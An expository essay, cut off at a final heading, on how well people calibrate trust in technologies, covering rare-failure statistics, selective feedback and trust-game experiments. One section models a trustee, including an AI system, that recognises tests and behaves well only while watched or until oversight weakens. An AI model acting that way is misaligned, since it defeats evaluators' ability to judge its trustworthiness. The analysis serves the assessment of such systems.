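# How well people judge which technologies to trust, and what this means for catastrophic risk

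## What it means to trust a technology correctly

People depend every day on things they have no practical way of checking, such as a medicine, an autopilot, a bank's software, or the advice of a doctor or a chatbot. Psychologists, engineers, economists and philosophers study this dependence as trust, and much of their work concerns whether people place it well. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on people and automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its automated navigation system too much. The system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. An officer on such a bridge sees a position on a display but cannot see how the system arrived at it, so he has to rely on his opinion of the system. The review also describes the opposite mistake, made by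 operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost benefits the controllers could have brought.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, proposed the definition of trust that later researchers use most. Trust is the willingness of one party (the trustor) to be vulnerable to the actions of a person, organisation or system (the trustee). The trustor expects the trustee to do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control it. Vulnerability separates trust from prediction. For example, employees can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do so again, but they don't trust him with bad news.

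Mayer and colleagues defined trust with managers and employees in mind. Lee and See extended the idea to machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Together, the two definitions describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another agent or a system because of how one expects it to act.

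Reliance means acting on the statements or actions of a person or system, whatever one thinks of them. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect whether people rely on something. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Staff may also use a tool they doubt because their employer requires it. People's reported trust often doesn't match their behaviour.

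A person is trustworthy if they have the ability, honesty and goodwill that would justify trust, and a machine is trustworthy if it is reliable and safe. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish this actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness that people perceive, since either can exist without the other. Making a system safe does not ensure that users will trust it, because they form impressions from whatever cues reach them, some of them irrelevant, much as good looks mislead people about character. The evidence is mixed on whether explaining how an AI system works leads people to trust it.

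### Competence and good intent

Mayer and colleagues traced trustworthiness to ability, benevolence (wishing the person trusting well, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). Lee and See use a parallel set for machines, based on what the automation does, how it works, and why its designers built it. Everett and colleagues use a simpler division between performance trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, and moral trust, the belief that an agent or system is honest and means no harm.

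Evidence that a trustee is competent can be worthless as evidence that it has good intentions. Customers who see a locksmith open every lock at the first attempt learn that he is skilled, but not whether he is honest. How much each belief counts towards overall trust depends on the trustee. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint on 20 AI systems in which judgements of performance were the better indicator of overall trust in Google Maps, and judgements of morality were the better indicator for autonomous killer drones. The distinction also matters for risk, because greater ability fixes incompetence but makes an ill-intentioned trustee more dangerous.

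A ship's navigation system has no intentions to judge, but Lee and See point out that it reflects its designers' purposes. Moral trust in such a machine is therefore largely trust in the people who made it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) finds that the concept of ability applies reasonably well to software, where it means functionality and reliability, but that benevolence and integrity fit poorly when the software is not an agent.

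### The gap and how to measure it

Lee and See draw good and bad trust as a graph, with a system's capability along one axis and a person's trust along the other. On the diagonal the two match, and trust is calibrated. Above it lies overtrust and below it undertrust (their word is distrust). The same idea in arithmetic is a signed gap:

gap = estimated trustworthiness − actual trustworthiness

If a navigation aid gives the right position 95% of the time, a sailor who expects 99% overtrusts it by 4 percentage points, and one who expects 80% undertrusts it by 15.

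A study can show that trust is miscalibrated only if it measures both how much people trust a technology and how much trust it deserves. A survey of attitudes measures only the first, so it cannot show whether people who distrust a technology are wrong to do so. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) showed 711 people a short video about police use of face recognition and 227 people one about paying by face recognition. Participants rated their trust on a nine-item questionnaire and chose among seven phrases ranging from complete distrust to complete trust. The researchers interpreted the bottom of that range as undertrust and the top as a possible sign of overtrust, but they did not measure how well either system worked. Complete trust in a payment system that never failed would be correct, as would complete distrust of one that always failed. The researchers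 present the scores as a first check that needs interpreting in context, and such scores can support little more than that.

Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, argues that researchers cannot tell from use, acceptance or delegation alone whether people's trust is calibrated, and must compare that behaviour with evidence of how the system performs. Irlenbusch also warns against treating every refusal as a misjudgement, since some people reject a system on principle, to protect their dignity or agency. Researchers also cannot directly compare a trust rating of 4 out of 5 with a failure rate of 2 per cent, so in cleaner designs they ask people for a probability, or observe whether people follow a system's good advice and reject its bad advice.

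A person's trust can be accurate on average without helping them choose between systems. Suppose five systems work 90 per cent of the time and five work 50 per cent of the time. Someone who expects all ten to work 70 per cent of the time has an average error of zero but can't tell which to use. Someone who puts the good ones at 80 per cent and the bad ones at 40 undertrusts every system by 10 points but can still choose a good one each time. Lee and See call this ability resolution, meaning how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. They add specificity, which concerns whether trust follows a system's particular functions and its changes from one moment to the next. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* may have had a fair idea of how well their navigation system worked over a season, but they needed to know how it was working on that voyage.

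### How much confidence is enough

Even a perfect estimate leaves open whether to rely. Mayer and colleagues proposed that a trustor weighs trust against perceived risk and takes the risk only when trust is the greater, but they left the comparison in words. Expected value makes it exact. Let B be the gain from justified trust, L the loss from misplaced trust, and p the probability that the trustee behaves well, and suppose that declining to rely brings neither gain nor loss. Relying then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

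p > L / (L + B)

If the gain B is 1 and the loss L is 9, the trustor should rely on the technology only if p exceeds 0.9. If L is 1,000,000 instead, p has to exceed 0.999999. In the table below, p is accurately estimated at 0.99 and stays fixed while the loss grows.

| Loss L (gain B = 1) | Rely only if p exceeds | Expected value of relying when p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | +0.90 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 |
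| 9,999 | 0.9999 | −99.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | −9,999.01 |

A trustee that behaves well 99 times in 100 is worth relying on in the first row but far too risky in the last, where its chance of failure is ten thousand times what the stakes allow. A person can estimate its reliability correctly and still be wrong to rely on it there. Losses as large as those in the last row are possible when a failure could cause a global catastrophe, an event that kills or disempowers a large share of humanity, up to extinction.

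The threshold depends on the ratio of loss to gain, and people who agree on p can disagree about that ratio. If B is also a million, the threshold falls to one half, so someone who expects a technology to end most disease may accept odds that someone who expects a convenience would find unacceptable. Loss and gain are both measured against what would happen without relying on the technology. A patient who will die untreated loses little if an experimental drug fails, so refusing it can be reckless.

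High stakes also change which errors matter. With L = 9, a person who estimates p at 0.6 when it is really 0.8 is 20 points out but still decides correctly, since both numbers are below 0.9. With L = 1,000,000, an estimate of 0.9999995 when the truth is 0.999998 is wrong by less than two parts in a million, but it reverses the decision. No researcher could detect an error that small with a questionnaire. The estimate of p also has to cover the whole exposure, because a system that behaves well with probability 0.999999 on each occasion has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million independent occasions without a failure. Past performance is an unreliable basis for such estimates, partly because the record may come from conditions unlike the ones that matter.

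### Two disputes about the terms

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. They argue that trust requires a trustee who can act out of goodwill or answer to a commitment, and that a machine can do neither. Everett and colleagues set out this argument and quote a version of it that calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". Critics of calling machines trustworthy also worry that, in practice, doing so may shift responsibility from the company that built the machine to the machine itself.

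The practical worry is fair, but the conceptual argument doesn't affect the question of accuracy. A sailor who expects too much of a navigation system runs aground whether we call his state of mind trust or reliance, and the gap and the threshold work just as well with "expectation" in place of "trust". Mayer and colleagues also wrote their definition for a trustee whom the trustor *perceives* as acting with volition. A farmer who plants and hopes for rain takes a risk but trusts nobody, because he doesn't see the weather as acting with volition. Many people do seem to see AI systems that way. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

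The philosophers are right that trusting a machine differs from trusting a person. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which people ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. Some participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller. Others could hand it to what they believed was a human operator but was actually the same controller. Participants' willingness to delegate to the supposed human depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared, but their willingness to delegate to the machine did not. However, trust was more strongly related to delegation when participants were dealing with the machine, which counts against the view that the concept of trust isn't useful for machines.

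In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that many studies of calibration count how often a user follows an AI system's predictions and treat the count as a sign of well-placed trust. Two users with the same count can differ widely in how well they judge the system's advice. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and two users each follow it 80 times. One follows every right answer, overrules every wrong one and scores 100. The other follows all 20 wrong answers and only 60 of the right ones, and scores 60. Researchers who know the correct answers can detect this difference by counting separately how often users follow right and wrong advice.

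Whether trust in a technology is well placed depends partly on what people trust it to do. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool for advice. The tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Mayer and colleagues insisted that the question "Do you trust them?" needs the qualification "to do what?" The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance but had no grounds for trusting it about safety.

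Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a useful idea in what decision theorists call small worlds, where people can list the possible outcomes. In large worlds they can't, and the tool may even change what the user wants, which changes the standard for judging it. Following the statistician Leonard Savage, Benk and Sokol add that expected-value reasoning does not apply in large worlds either.

If they are right, the objection applies to the threshold rule as well as to the studies. Nobody can calculate p to six decimal places for a technology without precedent, and L is a guess. The rule can still indicate how much evidence a claim of safety would need. A developer who can defend a figure no higher than 99 per cent has not made the case for relying on a system whose failure could be catastrophic. But where even the list of possible failures is incomplete, nobody can say with confidence whether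 the public trusts the technology too much or too little. Researchers can then only study people in cases where the answer is known, and argue about how far those habits carry over.

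## What theory says about learning to trust from experience

People who cannot inspect a technology usually judge it by its track record. A track record is good evidence about frequent failures, since a few dozen uses will normally reveal them, but much poorer evidence about rare failures, which matter most when the stakes are high.

### Rare failures

Take a surgeon who has performed an operation n times without a particular complication, and suppose that each operation carries the same independent chance p of causing it. The probability of n clean operations in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a run would be unlikely, so a statistician looks for the value of p at which it would occur only 5% of the time:

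(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be less than one in twenty, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients.

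After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If a failure does a million times as much harm as a success does good, this upper bound must fall to one in a million under the threshold rule, which takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

The rule measures how hard the test would have been for a bad system to pass. It does not give a 95% probability that the true failure rate is below 3/n. A Bayesian assessor instead starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the two kinds of "confidence" mean very different things. The rule is also pessimistic by design, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds.

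Engineers ran into this limit when they began using software to control aircraft. The requirement they quote most often for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't extravagant, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

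Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testers would have to wait an average of 10 billion hours to see a single failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
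| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. Systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could finish in 16 days, but a flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In a command and control system they also discuss, the total time on test rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated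 from the debugging records of six programs and estimated that the last fault to be fixed before each program met the aviation standard would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini derive that, for an assessor who starts with no view about a program and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An assessor who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, more or less has to believe the program is that reliable before the test begins.

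### What design evidence and proof can add

Engineers don't have to start from ignorance. They know how they built a system and how similar ones performed, and they can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini examined each of these sources of evidence and found that it adds something, but less than its advocates claim. If a design method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses the standard. A proof applies to a formal description of the program, which may omit something about the real machine or its surroundings. Combining a good design history with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, though not by orders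 of magnitude.

Design evidence has more force when a system is simple enough that it may contain no faults. Software doesn't wear out, so a program without faults will never fail through its own design. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, argue that good practice and proof are evidence for the probability that a program has no faults, which they call the "probability of perfection", and not for any particular failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor's shutdown system contains no faults, and believes that a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 demands. By Bayes' theorem, 1,000 clean tests raise that confidence to 86%, and 5,000 raise it to 99.7%. But if a faulty version would fail only once in a billion demands, 5,000 clean tests leave it at 70%. Testing and design evidence work well together when testing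 can expose the faults that the designers might have missed.

*Design for Validation* therefore urges engineers to choose designs they can validate rigorously, rather than build first and look for assurance afterwards. Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear industry guidelines never credit safety-critical software with a failure probability better than one in 10,000 demands, so plant designers need separate safety mechanisms as well. But their later article reports that a proposed British reactor required a protection system with a failure probability of at most one in a billion per demand, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years before.

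Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests practical since 1993, but as Littlewood and Strigini observe, the simulation and its checks may themselves be wrong. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, since a reactor protection system can have only a few lines of code while an air traffic control system is enormous. The reply that appeals to a system's design therefore works for some small systems but mostly fails for large, novel ones.

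For autonomous vehicles, *CUBICS* (2026) still describes mileage as an impractical way to demonstrate the rate of rare catastrophic events. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a developer exposes few people at first and expands deployment as evidence of safe operation accumulates. Experience in other settings helps only up to a point. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle completes 200 scenarios in a new setting without failure, which raises conservative assessors' confidence from 0.8 to 0.844. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its old setting raise it to about 0.899, close to the highest level that more evidence from that setting could support.

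### Why wrongly distrusted trustees stay distrusted

All of this assumes that somebody observes the result of every trial. In ordinary life, people often learn whether trust was justified only when they chose to trust, which is called selective feedback. An investor who turns away an honest broker never finds out that the broker was honest.

Suppose every trader in a market keeps his word 80% of the time. A buyer deals once with each trader, never returns to those who cheated him, and keeps dealing with the rest whatever happens later. He eventually rates the traders he kept at about 80%, which is correct. He still rates the other fifth, who cheated him on the first deal, at zero. His average rating is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 0% = 64%, which is 16 percentage points too low, even though he remembers every deal accurately.

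Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the effect can occur when a bad start leads people to collect less evidence, even if they don't stop completely. In his main illustration, a learner observes two results from a source with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If they average above zero, the learner observes ten more, and otherwise only one more. The learner then averages all the results.

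That final average comes out at −0.141 across learners, and 58.7% of them finish below the truth. A learner who starts at an average of +1 takes ten more results, which pull the expected average down to 1/6. A learner who starts at −1 takes only one more and stays at −2/3. With k results at the start, then h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, and a standard deviation of σ, the bias is

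bias = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

It vanishes when h equals l, and it grows as results become more variable.

Denrell shows that learners who update by Bayes' theorem, which makes proper allowance for small samples, are right on average. But when both the prior and the results follow normal distributions, more than half of these learners end up with an estimate below the average for that kind of trustee, and a minority with high estimates balance them out. So a majority can be too pessimistic even if everyone reasons well.

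The remedy is feedback that people get whether or not they trust. In a laboratory test reported in *Why So Cynical?*, people were less cynical if they learned how others would have behaved even when they had chosen not to trust them. Unavoidable contact can also provide this feedback. Denrell's earlier paper, *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, finds that bad first impressions are more likely to change when people are often exposed to one another. By the same logic, an employee who has to use a disliked program every day may discover that it works, while a customer who can avoid it will not.

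### When betrayal is rare or late

Selective feedback favours undertrust when bad outcomes are common enough to give many people a bad first impression. When they are rare, most people have only good experiences. Suppose a technology fails once in 10,000 uses and each person uses it 100 times. About 99% of users will see no failure (0.9999^100 = 0.990). If they conclude that it never fails, they overtrust it by a hundredth of a percentage point. The other 1% see a failure rate of at least one in 100 and undertrust it badly. Averaged over all users, these errors cancel. But if those who saw a failure then give up the technology, everyone still using it has seen none and overtrusts it.

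Misjudging a coffee machine's reliability by a hundredth of a percentage point is harmless. But if a technology's failure does 100,000 times as much harm as a success does good, relying on it makes sense only above a reliability of 0.99999. At 0.9999, each use has an expected value of about −9, where a success is worth 1. Nearly all the users would still rely on it, because of what they accurately remember.

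A clean record need not lead to overtrust. By the same formula that rates design methods, a cautious learner who has seen 100 successes and knows nothing else would expect the next use to fail with probability 1/102, far above the true rate. People overtrust when they assume that a technology that has never failed them doesn't fail, or when they start with a high opinion of it and have seen nothing to change their minds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the second pattern across four experiments with AI advisers. Participants tended to rely heavily on the advisers from the first trials, and did so less only when they saw evidence of errors. When they learned the right answers afterwards, they followed an always-accurate adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they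 followed the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time.

A clean safety record is also weaker evidence when harm is delayed. Suppose someone uses a product every day for ten years without harm. The rule of three seems to bound the risk per use at 3/3,650, or about 0.08%. But if the harm takes nine years to appear, only the first year's 365 uses have had time to reveal it, and the bound is ten times higher. If it takes longer than ten years, the record sets no bound, because every use could be doing damage that hasn't appeared yet. A person killed by a machine can't learn from having trusted it, and after a catastrophe that killed everyone, no one else would be left to learn from the mistake.

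### A trustee that can recognise a test

Unlike machines such as those in Butler and Finelli's calculations, people sometimes behave differently when they are being watched. A borrower may promptly repay several small loans to build a record that will get him a large loan, which he intends to keep.

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is untrustworthy. A trustworthy system passes every test, and an untrustworthy one passes each test with probability s. After n clean tests, Bayes' theorem gives

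P(untrustworthy) = 0.1 × s^n / (0.1 × s^n + 0.9)

If an untrustworthy system would fail each independent test 5% of the time, s is 0.95. After 100 clean tests, s^n is about 0.006, and the probability that the system is untrustworthy falls from 10% to about 0.07%. If an untrustworthy system always behaves well when watched, s is 1 and the probability stays at 10% however many tests the system passes, because both kinds of system are certain to pass.

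Most cases would lie in between. For example, the untrustworthy system might recognise some tests and behave well in those, but fail 5% of the tests it mistakes for real use.

| Share of tests it recognises | Chance of failing any one test | P(untrustworthy) after 100 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.07% | 100 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 6.3% | about 1,020 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 9.6% | about 10,260 |
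| 100% | 0% | 10% | no number is enough |

The middle rows are optimistic because they assume that the system recognises each test independently of the others. Tests from one laboratory may share a feature that lets the system recognise all of them. If there is an even chance that an untrustworthy system recognises all of the tests and an even chance that it recognises none, the probability never falls below about 5.3%, however many tests the examiner adds. Similarity between tests can also limit what they show when no deceit is involved. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a conservative assessor who suspects such similarity may eventually lose confidence as clean results accumulate. One possible explanation is that a very long clean run is also what the assessor would expect if the tests kept repeating the same easy question. In the paper's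 model, further clean tests no longer reduce confidence if the assessor assigns some probability to the system being free of faults.

Littlewood and Strigini insisted that test cases must be representative of real use, and admitted that this isn't always easy. A trustee that recognises tests can make them unrepresentative by deliberately behaving better in them than in real use. Good conduct under observation is therefore mainly evidence of competence in a person, or in an AI system that behaves well until oversight weakens. To learn about intentions, an examiner needs tests that the trustee cannot tell from real use, or evidence other than behaviour, such as what the trustee would gain from betrayal or how its internal workings produce its decisions.

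### When a biased judgement is the better policy

Given such poor evidence, it may be better to err towards the less harmful mistake. In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory, the idea that natural selection favours biased judgements when one kind of mistake has regularly done more harm than the other. For example, they argued that women tend to underestimate men's commitment because trusting an insincere suitor harmed ancestral women more than doubting a sincere one. A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast follows the same principle, since a false alarm is briefly annoying and a missed fire can kill someone.

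A bias can help only when people cannot adjust how high a probability they demand before relying on something. Someone who has accurate estimates and applies the threshold from the previous section will do at least as well as someone with a bias. Suppose a person relies on anything that seems more likely than not to work, although he gains 1 unit from a success and loses 9 from a failure, which makes the right threshold 0.9. If his estimates are accurate, he accepts a system with a reliability of 0.8 and loses 1 unit per use on average. If he underrates everything by 40 percentage points, he puts that system at 0.4 and rightly refuses it. He puts a system with a reliability of 0.95 at 0.55 and rightly accepts it.

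The same bias becomes harmful when the stakes change. If a failure does no more harm than a success does good, he should accept anything with a reliability above 0.5, but he will still turn down everything between 0.5 and 0.9. He won't notice the mistake, because he sees results only from what he accepts. Someone who learned to trust easily on low-stakes tools will make the opposite mistake and trust too much when tools gain control over something important. When failures do little harm, it can be sensible to trust slightly more than the evidence warrants, since extra trials may show that a trustee who failed early is reliable after all. That way of learning is too dangerous when a single failure would be catastrophic.

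### Many users of one system

A person learns little about a technology's rare failures from a few hundred uses, but a million people can learn about them by pooling their experience, though only if the failures occur separately. If a technology fails independently once in 10,000 uses, it will fail about 100 times when a million people each use it once. Reports of those failures can correct the excessive trust of people who have never seen it fail.

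Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm in a year. If they rely on unconnected trustees, about 1,000 of them suffer harm every year, give or take 32 or so (one standard deviation). If they all rely on one system that fails for everybody at once, nobody suffers harm in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining year a million people do. The average is the same. With N users, a chance q of harm for each, and a correlation ρ between any two users' failures, the standard deviation of the number harmed is

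√[N q (1 − q) (1 + (N − 1)ρ)]

A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 32 to about 3,160.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when a failure would strike all users at once. A year without such a failure is one trial, even with a million users, and the exact 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is then 95%. If the users' failures were independent, the year would count as a million trials, and the rule of three would put the bound at three in a million. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The switches ran the same software, and one fault in it brought down many of them.

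Relying on several systems instead of one helps, but less than it would if their failures were independent. If two programs written by separate teams each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in a million. But suppose all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails a tenth of the time. Each program still fails on one input in 1,000 overall, but both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also find clear evidence of some gain over a single version. A user who checks one system's answer against another's therefore gets the least protection on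 the hardest questions.

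## Experiments on how well people judge other people

In theory, selective feedback leads people to expect too little of strangers. To test this, researchers need to measure both what people expect of a stranger and what the stranger then does. The trust game, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, lets them do so.

### The trust game

*Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, 2025) describes a simple version of the trust game. A player receives $5 and either keeps it or passes it to an anonymous partner. If the player passes it on, the experimenter raises it to $20, and the partner either returns $10 or keeps everything. The two never meet and play together only once. A partner who cares only about money will keep the $20, and a player who expects that will keep the $5.

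The player stands to lose $5 or gain $5, so by the threshold rule they should pass the money on if the chance of repayment is above one half. Researchers ask the player to estimate that chance, then calculate the difference between the estimate and the share of partners who repay. This measure covers only moral trust, meaning trust in a partner's character, because returning $10 takes no skill. Zheng et al. (2023) modified the game in *When does competence matter?* because the classic version leaves out trust in a partner's competence.

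### Low expectations, frequent trust

In 2009 Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning published two studies of this kind, one with stakes of $5 and the other with stakes of €7.50. They asked players how likely their partner was to repay, and what chance of winning they would need before betting the same sum in a lottery with the same payoffs. Dunning and colleagues report the results.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
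|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of repayment | 45% | 59% |
| Partners who did repay | 79% | 90% |
| Average chance of winning demanded in the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Players whose estimate met their own minimum | 30% | 30% |
| Players who trusted | 64% | 56% |

Players underestimated the share of partners who would return money by 34 percentage points in the first study and 31 in the second. Given their estimates and their appetite for risk, only 30% of players should have passed the money on, but about twice as many did. This extra trust partly made up for their low estimates, though they still trusted less than their partners deserved. In the first study, passing on $5 brought back $7.90 on average, so each player who kept the money gave up about $2.90.

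Those players knew nothing about their partners. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed participants short videos of the people they might trust. Participants still underestimated how trustworthy those people were, whether or not accurate estimates earned them money. According to the psychologist Jeremy Dean, in *The Trust Gap*, 120 people watched 56 videos each and expected 52% of the people in them to repay, but 80% did. Participants who learned the truth about everyone, including those they had turned away, raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70% of the time. Those who learned the truth only about people they had trusted, or about no one, remained more cynical.

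Because the experimenters decided who got which feedback, this is good evidence that selective feedback helps keep people cynical. It doesn't show that selective feedback explains all of the cynicism, since estimates stayed 9 points too low even with full feedback. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions error management theory as another explanation, but the theory fits the 2009 results poorly. Underestimating strangers protects people only if it makes them refuse to trust, and most of these players trusted despite their low estimates.

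People are also too cynical about others outside trust games. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* reports a similar error in how people judge others' lying and cheating. The researchers suggest that people who feel tempted by real money may assume that others give in.

### Fear of betrayal or a duty of respect

A different experiment seemed to show that people are especially reluctant to trust other people. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered players a choice between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. For one group, chance decided the outcome. For another, a second person decided it, and that person earned $15 by choosing $15 for the player and $22 by choosing $8. Each player stated the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would gamble. The average was 37% when chance decided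 and 54% when a person did. In a third version, chance decided but the result also affected another person's earnings, and the average was 32%.

For someone who cares only about the average payoff, the right answer in all three versions is 2/7, or 29%, because the player risks $2 to gain $5. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed the extra caution to betrayal aversion, meaning that people suffer a further loss when another person, and not bad luck, causes the bad outcome. Their formula shows how large that loss would have to be. If S, G and B are the values a player puts on the sure, good and bad outcomes, then

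minimum acceptable chance = (S − B) / (G − B)

If the sure payoff is $10 and the good outcome pays $15, a player who requires at least a 32% chance of the good outcome when chance decides values the bad outcome at $7.65. A player who requires at least 54% when another person decides values it at $4.13. Being cheated would then feel about $3.50 worse than losing the same money by chance. The groups were small, with 25 to 31 decision-makers in each, but Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, in *Betrayal Aversion*.

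Dunning and colleagues think people feel pressure to trust strangers, because refusing implies that the stranger is dishonest and most people feel they ought not to insult someone like that. They tested this by having the partner flip a coin instead of choosing whether to repay, so that the partner's character no longer mattered. The coin slightly improved the odds of repayment, but the share of players who handed over their money fell from 67% to 44%. Players also thought it less rude to keep the money when a coin would decide.

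In two further studies, with 121 and 97 students, the researchers presented the same payoffs as a trust game and as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Students trusted 63% and 56% of the time in the trust game but cooperated only 31% and 36% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. They expected somewhat less of their partners in the prisoner's dilemma, but this explains only part of the difference. Reputation doesn't seem to explain the trust either, because people trusted just as often when nobody could find out what they had chosen. In an earlier study, 41% of those who trusted said they didn't want to or were ambivalent, while only 18% had similar doubts about whether they should.

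Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic Trust*, object that trusting others can't be a general social norm, because anyone who always followed it would be easy to exploit and people don't punish those who decline to trust. This is a good argument against a strict rule, but a weaker sense of obligation could still explain the experiments. For example, people mostly stay polite to strangers even though no one punishes them for rudeness.

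Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, tried to reconcile the two sets of results. They suggested that fear of betrayal makes people demanding when they set their conditions in advance, but that people don't like to show distrust when they face a yes-or-no decision about a particular person. They told 75 students the true odds of winning, either 46% or 80%, for both a trust game and a draw from an urn. In the draw, 29% of students gambled at the lower odds and 78% at the higher. The odds made much less difference in the trust game. At 46%, students were more willing to bet on a person than on the urn, although a bet at those odds loses money on average.

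Later work has weakened the case for betrayal aversion. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies with a total of 841 participants. People saw the same odds in the trust game as in a lottery, and the studies found no sign of betrayal aversion. *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2020) identifies a flaw in the original method. Players had to name their minimum before they knew the real odds, so a general dislike of unknown odds could have affected their answers. When Li and colleagues controlled for attitudes to unknown odds, they found no betrayal aversion either. The six-country study used the same question about minimum odds, so a dislike of unknown odds could also have affected its results.

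If the respect account is right, someone who asks for trust in person can get it from people who privately doubt them. Dunning and colleagues cite research on financial advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. The disclosure is meant to help clients reject the advice, but it can make rejecting it harder, because the client would seem to be calling the adviser dishonest.

### Overlooking the other side's incentives

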